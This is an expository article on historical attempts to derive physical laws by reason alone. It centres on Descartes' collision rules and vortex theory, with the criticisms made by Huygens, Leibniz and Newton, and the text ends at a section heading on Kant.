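# Failed attempts to derive physics from pure reason

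## What deriving physics without observation would mean

Physicists usually learn the laws of nature by observation and experiment. Since the seventeenth century, however, some philosophers and physicists have claimed to derive physical laws, the spacing of the planets or the constants of physics by reasoning alone, or nearly alone. René Descartes argued from the constancy of God, Immanuel Kant from the conditions that make experience possible, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington from the structure of measurement. Some writers now make a similar claim about a superintelligence, meaning a reasoner far better than any human at every intellectual task. They hold that it could infer physical law from very few observations.

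### The terms

A claim is *a priori* if a person can know it without relying on observation, and *empirical* if the evidence for it has to come from observation. Moser's *A priori* (2011) gives the truths of mathematics as the standard examples of a priori truths and the truths of natural science as the standard examples of empirical ones. The difference is not always obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* compares the sum 2 + 2 = 4 with the claim that two quarts of any liquid added to two more quarts make four quarts. Anyone can work out the sum by thinking, but the claim about liquids is empirical, even though it looks similar. It is also false, because alcohol and water take up less room mixed than apart.

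Most philosophers count knowledge as a priori if experience supplies none of the evidence for it, even if a person needed experience to learn what words like "liquid" or "weight" mean. A priori justification can also fall short of certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kant may have had good a priori grounds for believing that every event has a cause, though many physicists now think that some subatomic events are genuinely random.

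Kant called a claim *synthetic a priori* if it says something substantive about the world, beyond the meanings of its words, and can still be known a priori. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge, A Priori* gives two of Kant's examples, 7 + 5 = 12 and the proposition that the straight line between two points is the shortest. A law of nature also says something substantive about the world, so anyone who claims to derive one by pure reason is claiming synthetic a priori knowledge.

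A truth is *necessary* if it could not have been otherwise, and *contingent* if it could have been otherwise without contradiction. It is contingent that the Earth has one moon, since it could have had two, as Mars does. This distinction is about how things might have been, while the distinction between a priori and empirical is about how people find things out, and the two do not always match. Many philosophers hold that water is necessarily H₂O, although chemists had to discover its composition. So even if someone proved that the laws of nature are necessary, that would not by itself show that a person could find them without observation.

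In *Trialogue on the number of fundamental constants*, Okun separates constants that have units from constants that do not. The speed of light is about 300,000 in kilometres per second and about 186,000 in miles per second, so it has no single value that a philosopher could deduce. A *dimensionless constant* is the same in every system of units, so only constants of this kind could follow from mathematics alone. The mass of the proton divided by the mass of the electron is about 1,836, whether the masses are measured in grams or ounces. The fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, is also dimensionless and is about 1/137.036. *How fundamental are fundamental constants?* (2014) recommends framing the laws of physics in terms of dimensionless constants because they do not depend on the choice of units.

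A *free parameter* is a number that physicists have to measure because their theory doesn't determine it. *A Natural Introduction to Fine-Tuning* (2020) contrasts free parameters with derived constants, whose values follow from deeper facts of physics and mathematics. The fine-structure constant is a free parameter of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles and every force except gravity. *Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters* counts 26 free parameters in particle physics and 31 once cosmology is included. Those 31 numbers are a fair measure of how much current theory still depends on experiment and astronomical observation.

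*Underdetermination* occurs when several incompatible theories fit the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from Newton's mechanics. Newton believed that the universe as a whole was at rest, but his theory predicts the same observations if the whole universe is drifting at a constant velocity.

### Four claims that people run together

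Deriving physics from reason can mean any of four things, and an argument against one may not refute the others.

The boldest claim is that physics needs no observation at all. Friedrich Schelling and the German Romantic philosophers of nature came close to this view in the early nineteenth century. According to Kragh (2017), in *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts*, they held that the laws of nature coincide with the laws of reason and are true a priori, so testing them by experiment makes no sense. Some able experimenters learned from the movement without going so far. Hans Christian Ørsted got from it his belief that electricity and magnetism are one, but as Kragh notes, the belief became a discovery only when he verified it in 1820.

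A more cautious thinker may claim only that the *form* of the laws follows from what any experience requires. Perhaps no being could experience a world without lasting objects and regular causes. If so, any being with experiences could know in advance that its physics will include both, but it would still have to measure quantities such as the strength of gravity. This argument assumes one fact, that somebody is having experiences.

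Another claim is that the values of the dimensionless constants follow from mathematical structure, as the value of π does. A surveyor can measure the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, but a mathematician can calculate it to any number of decimal places. Eddington thought the fine-structure constant was a number of this kind. A person could agree with him and still accept that physicists needed experiments to find the right structure. Schellekens (2008) disagrees with Eddington, arguing in *The Emperor's Last Clothes?* that the present understanding of the Standard Model makes a mathematically defined value for the constant very unlikely.

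The mildest claim is that a few observations suffice if good principles accompany them. This is much closer to ordinary scientific practice. Newton, quoted by Smeenk and Schliesser in *Newton's Principia*, described the task as discovering forces from the phenomena of motion and then demonstrating other phenomena from those forces. The difficulty is getting from the observations to the principles. According to *Charles Sanders Peirce and the Abduction of Einstein* (2016), Albert Einstein thought that the basic concepts of physics are free inventions of the human mind, and that any attempt to deduce them logically from sense experience must fail. Similarly, infinitely many different curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph, and adding a point rules out infinitely many of them but still leaves infinitely many.

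How much this analogy proves is disputed. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) argues that the claim that evidence always underdetermines theory is little more than speculation and rests on a poor account of induction. Data can fit two theories but support one better, for instance because that one follows from a wider theory with independent support. If that is right, we might be able to infer a lot from a small body of evidence, but how much would depend on the number of observations and where the principles came from.

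### Why consistency is not enough

One argument that physics needs observation is that logic rules out only those descriptions of the world that contradict themselves. Many systems of physics are consistent in themselves but incompatible with one another, so logic alone cannot determine which one is true of our world.

The classic source is *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where Hume wrote that the contrary of every matter of fact is possible because it can never imply a contradiction. *Hume's Fork, and His Theory of Relations* (2017) explains that Hume distinguished matters of fact from relations of ideas to mark the limits of deductive proof. Hume's principle may not hold for every matter of fact. If water is necessarily H₂O, then water with some other composition is impossible, even though people can describe it without any obvious contradiction. But the argument about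 physics needs only two consistent systems that disagree, and these are easy to produce.

In our world, the gravitational attraction between two bodies falls off very nearly as the square of the distance, so at twice the distance the pull is a quarter as strong. In a world where it fell off as the cube, the pull at twice the distance would be an eighth as strong. A planet moving at speed *v* in a circle of radius *r* accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*r*, and gravity supplies this acceleration. Under the inverse-square law, *v*²/*r* = *k*/*r*², where *k* is a constant that depends on the central star. The period *T* is the circumference 2π*r* divided by *v*, so *T*² is proportional to *r*³. Under the inverse-cube law, *v*²/*r* = *k*/*r*³, and *T*² is proportional to *r*⁴. Saturn is about 9.5 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. If the Earth's year kept its present length, Saturn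 would take about 29 years to orbit the Sun in the inverse-square world and about 90 in the inverse-cube world.

The equations for inverse-square and inverse-cube gravity both have solutions that a student can work out, and a contradiction in either set would be a contradiction in ordinary calculus. The inverse-cube world is therefore as consistent as ours. We reject it because astronomers have observed that Saturn takes 29 years to orbit the Sun.

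Roger Cotes, who edited the second edition of Newton's *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, used astronomical observations to support the inverse-square law of gravity in his 1713 preface. He cited two facts: the squares of the planets' periods are proportional to the cubes of their distances, and the long axes of their orbits stay almost fixed in direction. The long axis of the Moon's orbit does turn slowly. Cotes noted that if the law of force were the whole cause of this turning, the exponent would be nearly sixty times closer to 2 than to 3, or about 2.016. He thought it truer to keep the exact square and attribute the turning to other causes. This is an example of underdetermination, because the same slow rotation fits either an exponent slightly above 2 or an exact square with some outside disturbance.

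One argument against the inverse-cube world depends on the existence of living observers, which is a fact and not part of logic. A defender of pure reason might say that this world was never a serious rival, because a planet nudged off its circular orbit would drift steadily inward or outward, and nobody could live on it long enough to do physics. That may well be true, but the defender has then moved from claiming that no observation is needed to something more like a claim about what experience requires.

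### The rationalist's reply

Few rationalists have thought they could rely on consistency alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* lists three theses that can make someone a rationalist. The relevant one is that intuition, together with deduction from what one intuits, can justify beliefs about the world. On this view, the reasoner starts from intuited premises that go beyond the requirement to avoid contradiction.

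Leibniz drew almost the same line between mathematics and physics as Hume later did. In *Mr. Leibnitz's Second Paper*, part of his exchange of 1715 and 1716 with Newton's defender Samuel Clarke, he wrote that the principle of contradiction is enough to demonstrate all of arithmetic and geometry. Physics also needs the principle of *sufficient reason*, which says that nothing happens without a reason why it should be so and not otherwise. For example, a balance with equal weights and everything else alike on both sides stays at rest, because there is no reason for one side to go down. Leibniz believed that the same principle could establish the existence of God and, "in some Measure", the principles of force.

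So the consistency argument rules out only derivations from logic alone. Anyone who uses more than logic has to name the extra premise, which can then be examined. Cotes wrote that a man who hopes to find the laws of nature by the inward light of reason must suppose either that the universe exists by necessity and the laws follow from that necessity, or that God chose the laws and that he himself, "a poor little man", has seen what it was best for God to choose. Cotes saw no trace of necessity in the laws and thought little of the second option. Other premises are possible. Descartes, Kant and Eddington each had a different one, and others have proposed the pattern of a number series, the equivalence of all observers, or the uniqueness of some piece of mathematics. For each premise, one has to ask whether it is true and whether it leads to the law without help from observation.

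### Hidden empirical input

Leibniz's balance shows how such help enters a derivation. Archimedes began with equal weights at equal distances and derived the general law of the lever, on which two weights balance if they are inversely proportional to their distances from the pivot. Suppose a weight of 2 hangs one unit to the left of the pivot and a weight of 1 hangs two units to the right. Now suppose we replace the weight of 2 with two weights of 1, placed one unit to either side of where it hung. One is at the pivot, and the other is two units to the left, as far from the pivot as the weight on the right. This arrangement is symmetrical and must balance, so the original must have balanced too.

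The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach argued in *The Science of Mechanics* that Archimedes had assumed the exact proportion at the replacement step rather than deriving it from symmetry. Exchanging one weight of 2 for two separated weights of 1 makes no difference only if a weight's turning effect is the weight multiplied by its distance, which is what Archimedes set out to prove. If the turning effect instead grew with the *square* of the distance, equal weights at equal distances would still balance, consistent with Leibniz's principle. But the weight of 2 at distance 1 would have a turning effect of 2, against 4 for the weight of 1 at distance 2, so the original lever would tip to the right. The two weights that replace the weight of 2 would have effects of 4 and 0, and with them the lever would balance. Balance after the exchange would therefore not show that the lever balanced before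 it. Symmetry is compatible with both rules, and people know which one holds because they have used levers.

Some historians think Mach was unfair, because Archimedes also assumed that exchanges of this kind preserve equilibrium. If they are right, Archimedes stated the premise openly, but it is still a premise about how weights behave, and it does not follow from symmetry.

*Hidden empirical input* is an observed fact that enters a supposedly pure deduction through the choice of premises, steps or target value. In the lever example, it enters through a step. Input through the target value is harder to spot because it leaves no mark on the finished argument. Suppose laboratories have measured a dimensionless constant to be 31. A scholar tries to deduce it from two things he considers self-evident, that space has three dimensions and that every line has two directions. He tries 3 × 2, which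 gives 6, then 2³, which gives 8, and 3³, which gives 27. He then adds 2² to 3³ and gets 31. He thinks of a reason for each term and publishes only the reasons and the sum.

He used the measured value to decide when to stop trying formulas, although no measurement appears in his paper and its arithmetic is correct. If laboratories had reported 35, he could have stopped at 3³ + 2³, and if they had reported 17, at 3² + 2³, with reasons no worse than the ones he published. He need not be dishonest, since he may sincerely regard his earlier attempts as mistakes that he corrected.

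A deduction with hidden input from observation can still reach a true conclusion, such as the law of the lever, but it doesn't show that the method works without observation. If the scholar's reasoning worked only because he already knew the answer, it gives no reason to trust him to derive a constant that nobody has measured.

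## Laws from God's constancy: Descartes' rules of collision and planetary vortices

René Descartes set out his physics most fully in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644). The book begins with the existence and perfection of God and goes on to the laws of motion, the orbits of the planets, magnetism and fire. Descartes wrote that he would accept as true in physics only what he could deduce from common notions that cannot be doubted, as clearly as in a mathematical proof. The mathematician Edmund Whittaker later compared Eddington with Descartes.

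Descartes concluded from the nature of matter that whirlpools of fluid carry the planets round the Sun. He also used God's constancy to derive a conservation law, three laws of motion and seven rules for collisions.

### From matter to whirlpools

Descartes asked what a body needs in order to be a body. He argued that it doesn't need hardness, because if bodies always moved away from our hands, we would never feel it, and they would still be bodies. It doesn't need colour or weight either, since a transparent stone has no colour and fire has hardly any weight. If we take away everything a body could lose, only its extension in length, breadth and depth remains, so he concluded that matter is nothing but extension.

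Space is extended too, so if matter is just extension, every region of space is full of matter and a vacuum is impossible. Descartes imagined God removing everything from a jar and letting nothing else in. There would then be nothing between the sides of the jar, so they would touch.

In a world with no empty space, a body can move only by displacing the body ahead, which must displace another in turn. The last body in the series must enter the place the first is leaving at the same moment, so all motion takes place in closed loops. Descartes compared this to liquid circulating in a ring-shaped pipe of uneven width, flowing faster where the pipe is narrow.

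In Part 3 of the book, Descartes supposed that the matter around the Sun turns like a whirlpool, or *vortex*, and carries the planets as an eddy in a river carries bits of straw. Like planets, straws near the centre complete a circle sooner than those further out, some also spin, and few follow a perfect circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Physics*, a circling planet and the fluid around it both tend to move away from the centre, and the planet settles where the two tendencies are equal. If the planet's tendency is weaker, the fluid pushes it inward. Descartes explained the weight of objects on Earth in the same way.

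Descartes' first step, defining matter as extension, was open to doubt even then. The English philosopher Henry More objected that a body also keeps other bodies out of its place, which extension alone does not explain. Descartes replied that if one extended thing penetrated another, some extension would vanish, and what has vanished does not penetrate anything. But this reply assumes that empty space is impossible, which the definition of matter was supposed to prove.

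In a world with no empty space, matter must move in closed loops, but many small eddies would meet that requirement as well as one great vortex around the Sun. Descartes chose a single large vortex with faster inner parts because astronomers had found that the planets all orbit in the same direction and that the inner ones complete their orbits sooner. He did acknowledge that the vortex was a supposition.

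### From God's constancy to the laws of motion

According to Descartes, God gave matter a certain amount of motion when he created it. Part of God's perfection is that he never changes, in himself or in the way he acts, so he preserves the same amount for ever. Descartes measured a body's motion by multiplying its size by its speed. If one body has size 3 and speed 5 and another has size 2 and speed 4, their total motion is 23, and it is still 23 after they collide. Direction does not count, so a body that reverses direction and keeps the same speed has as much motion as before.

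Descartes thought three laws of nature also followed from God's constancy. The first is that a thing left to itself stays in the same state, so a moving body keeps moving. The second is that a moving body left to itself goes in a straight line. The third is that a body that hits a stronger one changes direction and loses no motion, while a body that hits a weaker one pushes it along and loses as much motion as it gives.

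Descartes argued that a moving body tends to continue in a straight line because God preserves its motion as it is at each instant, without regard to how it was moving a moment before. A stone whirling in a sling has a direction at each instant, but its path is curved only over a stretch of time, so God preserves the direction and not the curve. Descartes also appealed to experience, noting that a stone leaves a sling in a straight line and citing the flight of a javelin to support his law that motion continues.

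These appeals to experience matter because God's constancy does not determine what stays constant. A follower of Aristotle could say that an unchanging God keeps bodies in the same place, so motion dies away unless something renews it. The premise is so flexible that Descartes could argue that, since God set up collisions when he made the world, the continual changes in created things are evidence that God does not change.

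Leibniz, who also believed in a perfect God, attacked Descartes' choice of size times speed as the conserved quantity in 1686. He reasoned that it takes as much effort to lift a one-pound body four feet as to lift a four-pound body one foot. Galileo had found that the speed of a falling body grows as the square root of the height, so if both bodies fall back and the four-pound body lands with speed 1, the one-pound body lands with speed 2. By Descartes' measure the heavy body then has 4 units of motion and the light one 2, although raising them took equal effort. Size times the *square* of the speed is 4 for both. Leibniz concluded that nature preserves this quantity, which he called living force. His argument depended on how fast bodies fall, so theology could not have settled the matter.

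The seven rules of collision apply the third law to two perfectly hard bodies moving along one line. Descartes treated a collision as a contest in which the stronger body determines the outcome. Under Rule 1, two equal bodies that meet at equal speeds both bounce back at those speeds. It is the only one of the seven that gives the right result for bodies that rebound without loss. Under Rule 2, if one of the bodies is slightly larger, it carries on at full speed and only the other turns round. Leibniz objected that a difference in size too small to measure could not change the outcome so much, a problem anyone could have noticed by comparing the two rules on paper.

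### What Descartes left to experience

Descartes thought reason could settle only some questions in physics. He wrote in Part 3 of the *Principles* that his principles had far more consequences than anyone could observe in the visible world, so he looked at the phenomena to decide which effects to explain, though he said he would not use them to prove anything. He thought people could work out by reason that matter has many moving parts and that their total motion stays the same, but not how big the parts are, how fast they go or what loops they follow. God could have arranged these in countless ways, so people have to learn from experience which he chose. Descartes also took the distances of the planets from astronomy. He put the Sun 600 or 700 Earth diameters away, when the true figure is about 11,700.

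Descartes offered his account of how the heavens formed as a hypothesis, and said openly that it was false. He believed that God had created the world complete, with full-grown plants and adult human beings, but he thought people would understand it better if they imagined it growing out of particles of equal size. He added that almost any other starting point would do, because the laws of nature would take matter through every form it can have until it reached the present one. This made the hypothesis very hard to test, since observing the present world could not show which starting point was right.

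Near the end of the book Descartes illustrated underdetermination by comparing God to a craftsman, who can make two clocks that look the same and keep time equally well but have different works inside. God, he argued, could likewise have produced everything we see in many different ways. Descartes thought he had done enough if his account agreed with all the phenomena, even if the hidden causes were different from the ones he described.

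He then argued that his account was still probably true. He compared it to decoding a message by replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet and finding that the result makes good sense. The guess about the code could be wrong, but this is hard to believe if the message is long. Similarly, Descartes thought that his few principles explained too many facts about magnetism, fire and the heavens to be false. In the next section he suggested that readers might even count his results as absolutely certain.

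The comparison with a code works only if the reader keeps to one key, because someone who can change the key at every line can make sense of any message. Descartes left himself a good deal of this freedom, since he could give his invisible particles whatever shapes an effect seemed to need. To explain magnetism, for example, he proposed screw-shaped particles that pass through threaded pores.

Descartes left much less to experience in the rules of collision, and said the last one needed no proof because it was self-evident. He admitted that experience often seems to conflict with the rules, but argued that they hold for perfectly hard bodies isolated from all others, and that no such bodies exist in our part of the universe. Experiments with real bodies such as billiard balls therefore could not refute the rules, but the rules still had to be consistent with one another.

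### One collision under two rules

In Rule 4, a body that hits a larger one at rest bounces back at its original speed, and the larger one does not move, however hard it is hit. In Rule 5, a body that hits a smaller one at rest moves on together with it, at the speed that keeps the total of size times speed the same.

Suppose a body of size 1 moves to the right at speed 3 and hits a resting body of size 2. By Rule 4 the small body bounces back to the left at speed 3, and the large body stays where it is.

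Now suppose an observer is travelling to the right at speed 3, level with the small body before the collision. To this observer, the small body is at rest and the large one is approaching from the right at speed 3, so Rule 5 applies. The large body has 2 × 3 = 6 units of motion. The bodies' combined size is 3, so they should move off together to the left at speed 2. Since the observer is moving right at speed 3, people on the ground should see both bodies move right at speed 1.

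| Outcome, as seen from the ground | Small body (size 1) | Large body (size 2) | Speed at which they separate | Total size × speed (3 before impact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 4 | 3 to the left | at rest | 3 | 3 |
| Rule 5, applied by the travelling observer | 1 to the right | 1 to the right | 0 | 3 |
| Perfectly elastic collision | 1 to the left | 2 to the right | 3 | 5 |

The rules predict that the bodies fly apart or stay together, depending on which observer's measurements of speed are used. But observers who disagree about how fast a body is moving must still agree on whether the two bodies are touching.

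The last row of the table shows the result for perfectly elastic bodies, which rebound without loss. Momentum, which is size (strictly, mass) times speed with motion to the left counted as negative, is 3 before the collision and 4 − 1 = 3 after it. Leibniz's living force is 9 before and 1 + 8 = 9 after. Descartes' own quantity rises from 3 to 5. To the travelling observer, however, the small body leaves at speed 4 and the large one at speed 1, both to the left, so Descartes' quantity is 6 before and after, and whether it is conserved depends on the observer. The outcome under Rule 5 does occur in nature when the bodies stick together, as lumps of wet clay do.

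According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one possible defence of Descartes does not fit his own definition of motion. The defence is that rest and motion are different states, so only one of the two rules applies, depending on which body is really at rest. But in Descartes' strict sense, a body moves when it leaves the bodies that touch it. This definition doesn't determine whether two separated bodies are approaching each other, because one of them may be standing still while its neighbours stream past. Applying the rules requires measuring both bodies from a single outside standpoint. Descartes also held that when two bodies in contact separate, the motion belongs to both equally.

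The two rules contradict each other only if an observer's own steady motion makes no difference to the laws of collision. Logic alone does not guarantee this principle, and both rules might hold in a universe where experiments could detect absolute rest. But the principle had good evidence behind it by 1644. Pierre Gassendi had tested it in 1640 on a moving galley, where stones dropped from the mast landed at its foot.

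### Huygens on the boat

Christiaan Huygens, whose father knew Descartes, based the correct theory of collisions on this principle. Van Holten (2025), in *On Huygens' derivation of the laws of elastic collisions*, finds most of the results in notes from 1652 and a manuscript from 1656. The Royal Society heard a paper on them, *De motu corporum ex mutuo impulsu*, on 7 January 1669, but the full treatise came out only in 1703, eight years after Huygens died.

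*Huygens' Boat* (Norton 2023) quotes a passage in which a man on a smoothly moving boat makes two equal balls collide at equal speeds, as measured on the boat. Huygens assumed that they rebound at equal speeds, as they would on land. Suppose each ball moves at speed 1 relative to the boat, and the boat passes the shore at speed 1. A friend on the shore sees one ball at rest and the other coming towards it at speed 2. After the collision, the friend sees the moving ball stop and the other leave at speed 2. So when a ball hits an equal ball at rest, it loses all its speed. Under Descartes' rule for this case, the moving ball would instead bounce back with part of its speed.

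Huygens then takes up unequal bodies in the treatise, which *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XVI. Percussion* (1929) printed in Latin and French. He assumed, as Descartes did, that a large moving body gives some motion to a small one at rest and loses some of its own. If this collision happens on a boat moving at the large body's speed in the opposite direction, then from the shore the large body is at rest and the small one runs into it. On the boat the large body slows down, so from the shore it starts to move. Any body, however large, therefore moves when any other body, however small, hits it, and Rule 4 is false.

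Similar arguments showed that two hard bodies separate at the speed at which they approached. This did not determine each body's speed, so Huygens also used facts about weight. He imagined the bodies gaining their initial speeds by falling, then climbing again with the speeds they had after colliding. Evangelista Torricelli had stated that connected weights cannot raise their common centre of gravity by themselves. With Galileo's law of fall, this implies that the total of size times speed squared is the same before and after the collision.

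In the example with sizes 1 and 2, two outcomes satisfy both conditions for an observer on the ground. The small body may bounce back at speed 1 while the large one moves off at speed 2, or the small body may bounce back at speed 3 while the large one stays still. Rule 4 predicts the second outcome. Ruling it out requires the relativity of motion, because the outcome fails only for a moving observer. For one who keeps moving at the small body's original velocity, the total of size times speed squared would rise from 18 to 54.

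Huygens succeeded partly through reasoning. Tufts University's *Huygens and the Beginnings of Rational Mechanics* (2014) points out that the principle of relativity, one of his premises, rested mainly on a priori argument at the time. But his other premises came from experience with falling bodies and weights, and he said his theory was "not alien to reason and agrees above all with experiments". Members of the Royal Society and the French physicist Edme Mariotte tested it with colliding pendulums. The Royal Society's results agreed with the theory in general, though the figures were rough because the balls were not perfectly elastic and the air slowed them.

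The theory also had surprising consequences. If five balls are lined up, each half the size of the one before, and the largest hits the next, the smallest leaves at about 3.2 times the largest ball's initial speed. Without the three middle balls, it leaves at only 1.9 times that speed. Even with imperfect balls, an experimenter could check that the middle ones make a large difference.

### Testing the vortices

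The vortex theory stayed popular for much longer than the collision rules. It used ordinary pushing to explain why the planets all orbit in the same direction. The historian Thomas Kuhn, quoted by Schuster (2019) in *Waterworld*, called the vision inspired but thought Descartes had examined its parts with very little critical care. Descartes never calculated how long each planet should take to complete its orbit. Johannes Kepler had already worked out from observation that the period grows as the 3/2 power of the distance from the Sun, and he published this law, which Cotes later cited, in 1619.

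Newton did the calculation for the vortices in Book II of the *Principia* (1687). He imagined a spinning globe dragging an endless fluid round with it, and divided the fluid into thin shells. He assumed the friction between neighbouring shells is proportional to their area of contact and to the speed at which they slide past each other.

If the flow is steady, the friction on the inner face of a shell must equal the friction on its outer face. The area grows as *r*², where *r* is the distance from the centre, so the sliding speed must fall as 1/*r*². The sliding speed is *r* times the difference between the shells' rates of turning, so that difference falls as 1/*r*³. Adding up the differences from *r* outwards gives a rate of turning that falls as 1/*r*². The period therefore grows as *r*², which is the result in Proposition 52. For a long spinning cylinder, the same method gives a period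 proportional to *r*.

If orbital periods grew as the square of the distance from the Sun, Saturn, which is 9.54 times as far out as Earth, would take 9.54², or about 91 years, to complete an orbit. If they grew in proportion to the distance, as in the vortex around a cylinder, it would take about 9.5 years. Neither matches the observed period of 29.5 years, which agrees with Kepler's law.

Newton mistakenly balanced the forces on the two faces of each shell instead of their turning effects, which also depend on the distance from the axis. The physicist George Stokes pointed this out in the nineteenth century. With the correction, the period in a spherical vortex grows as the cube of the distance and Saturn's year becomes about 870 Earth years, so Newton's calculation had understated how badly the vortex disagreed with observation.

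In *The General Scholium to Isaac Newton's Principia* (1713), Newton stated the difficulty without relying on friction. A planet speeds up as it nears the Sun, so that the line joining them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. If a fluid carries the planet, the fluid's period must grow as the square of the distance from the Sun. But to match the periods of different planets, it must grow as the 3/2 power of the distance. And if the small vortices around Jupiter and Saturn are to float undisturbed in the large one, all parts of the large one should turn in the same time. No single fluid can meet all three requirements. Jupiter's moons also obey the 3/2 power, as Newton reported in *The Mathematical Principles*, so the small vortices would have to reproduce it too.

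Comets were also a problem for the vortex theory. Descartes thought that they travelled beyond Saturn, and in the historian William Whewell's account of the theory, they glided from one vortex into the next. But the comet of 1680 passed very close to the Sun, and other comets cross the planets' paths at all angles. Some orbit the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets. A fluid dense enough to carry Jupiter ought to slow such a comet or turn it round, but astronomers saw no sign of this.

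### Repairs by Leibniz and Bernoulli

These arguments did not end the vortex theory, because a Cartesian could always suppose a different fluid. In 1689 Leibniz proposed a vortex in which the fluid's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. A planet in such a fluid sweeps out equal areas in equal times, as Kepler had found that planets do. Leibniz added a separate motion towards and away from the Sun and obtained an elliptical orbit with an inverse-square attraction.

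But a circle twice as wide has twice the circumference, and if the fluid there moves at half the speed, it takes four times as long to go round. Leibniz's vortex therefore gave Saturn an orbital period of 91 years, the same figure as Newton's. He later answered that each planet has its own band of fluid that follows his rule, while the speeds of different bands follow another rule. The historian Domenico Bertoloni Meli has used Leibniz's notes to show that he had already studied the *Principia* when he wrote his essay, though he said he had seen only a review. He therefore knew which law of force his vortex had to produce.

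Johann Bernoulli won the Paris Academy of Sciences' prize of 1730 with a defence of Descartes. He replaced Newton's assumptions about the fluid with others that gave the 3/2 power in Kepler's law. No one could show that these assumptions were wrong, because the fluid had never been measured. But Bernoulli had chosen them because they led to Kepler's law, so the law could not count as evidence for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for the failure of vortex theory. It lacked a systematic mathematical treatment, and experiments with spinning barrels full of small particles did not turn out as Descartes had predicted.

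### The shape of the Earth

Newton's theory also predicted that the Earth, as a spinning globe held together by gravity, should bulge at the equator. Newton calculated that an Earth of uniform density should have a radius one part in 230 shorter at the pole than at the equator. He already had some evidence. In 1672 Jean Richer had found that a pendulum beating seconds had to be 2.8 millimetres shorter at Cayenne, near the equator, than in Paris, which means that gravity is weaker at Cayenne.

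Surveyors could test the prediction by measuring how far north they had to travel for the height of the stars to change by one degree. On a flattened Earth the ground curves less near the poles, so a degree is longer there, while on an Earth stretched towards the poles, like a lemon, it is shorter.

Jacques Cassini finished a survey of France in 1718 and found that degrees of latitude were shorter in the north, the opposite of what Newton expected. The average degree was 57,097 toises south of Paris and 56,960 north of it, a toise being about 1.95 metres. The difference was only a quarter of one per cent, and an error in sighting the stars could easily have produced it. To compare places much further apart, the Academy sent one party in 1735 to a part of Peru that is now in Ecuador, and another in 1736 to Lapland under Pierre-Louis Maupertuis.

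| Place | Length of one degree (toises) |
|---|---|
| Peru, near the equator | about 56,750 |
| France, remeasured in 1740 | about 57,070 |
| Lapland, near the Arctic Circle | about 57,440 |

The degree gets longer towards the pole, so the Earth is flattened. A Swedish survey at the start of the next century found that the Lapland figure was more than 200 toises too long, but the Lapland degree was still the longest after the correction. The figures for Peru and France together imply a flattening of about one part in 300, and the modern value is one in 298.

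Some historians, including John Greenberg, doubt that Cartesian physics ever really predicted an elongated Earth, although popular accounts often describe the dispute as a contest that Newton won against Descartes. Descartes did not derive an elongated Earth, and Huygens, who explained gravity by whirling matter, calculated in 1690 that the Earth should be flattened by one part in 578. The elongated Earth came from Cassini's survey, and Cartesians such as Jean-Jacques Dortous de Mairan tried to explain it afterwards. If these historians are right, the expeditions confirmed Newton's prediction and corrected Cassini's measurements, but they did not refute anything that followed from vortices. The vortex theory could accommodate either shape, which shows how little followed from it.

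Halley's comet provided a stricter test. Edmond Halley had argued in 1705 that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single body that would return around the end of 1758. This comet goes round the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets. Alexis Clairaut, with Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, calculated that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay it by 618 days. They expected it to pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so on 13 March. No defender of vortices had produced a comparable calculation.

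### Gravity without a cause

Cartesians objected that Newton said the Sun attracts the planets across empty space but did not explain how. This was a serious objection, and the success of his predictions did not answer it. To Huygens and Leibniz, Newton's attraction looked like a return to the occult qualities of medieval philosophy, in which a stone falls because it has a tendency to fall. The vortex theory may have been wrong, but it did propose a mechanism. Huygens presented his own theory of the cause of gravity in 1669, and van Holten mentions later attempts by Nicolas Fatio de Duillier, Georges-Louis Le Sage and Lord Kelvin to explain gravity by the impacts of particles.

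Newton replied in the *General Scholium* that he had not been able to find the cause of gravity from the phenomena and would not invent one. He thought it enough that gravity exists, acts according to the laws he had set out, and accounts for the motions of the heavens and the sea. One of his rules of reasoning in *The Mathematical Principles* is to treat a law inferred from phenomena as true, or very nearly true, until other phenomena correct it, whatever hypotheses anyone can imagine against it. The reply works as a defence of the inverse-square law, because a law can be correct even if nobody knows why it holds. But it leaves open whether there is more to explain, and Newton thought there was. He wrote to the scholar Richard Bentley in 1693 that it was absurd to suppose that one body could act on another through a vacuum without anything in between.

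The Cartesians turned out to be partly right about this. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's in 1915, gravity does not act instantly at a distance. Matter affects the geometry of space and time nearby, and changes spread from there at the speed of light. But nothing in the theory resembles a fluid pushing on planets, and Einstein developed it with the help of Newton's law, which was based on observation.

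### What survived

Physicists still accept that a body left to itself moves in a straight line at constant speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Descartes with a distinctive formulation of this law, since Galileo and the Dutch scholar Isaac Beeckman both seem to have thought that undisturbed motion could be circular. Newton combined Descartes' first two laws in his first law. Descartes, however, mistakenly treated rest and steady motion as different states, which causes the conflict between Rules 4 and 5. This mistake may be why van Holten calls Huygens the first to state the law correctly.

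Descartes derived both the law of inertia and the false claim that the total of size times speed never changes from God's constancy. So the truth of the law of inertia is poor evidence that this premise can lead to laws of nature. People had to look at slings, ships and colliding balls to learn which of the two conclusions to keep.

The idea that some quantity stays the same through every change also lasted, though physicists replaced Descartes' quantity with momentum and energy. Their reason for energy conservation sounds a little like his. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that, for a very wide class of theories, energy is conserved if the laws do not change with time. But to use her theorem, a physicist has to know the laws already to work out what energy is, and has to find out by observation whether they stay the same.

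## Laws from the conditions of experience: Kant's foundations of mechanics

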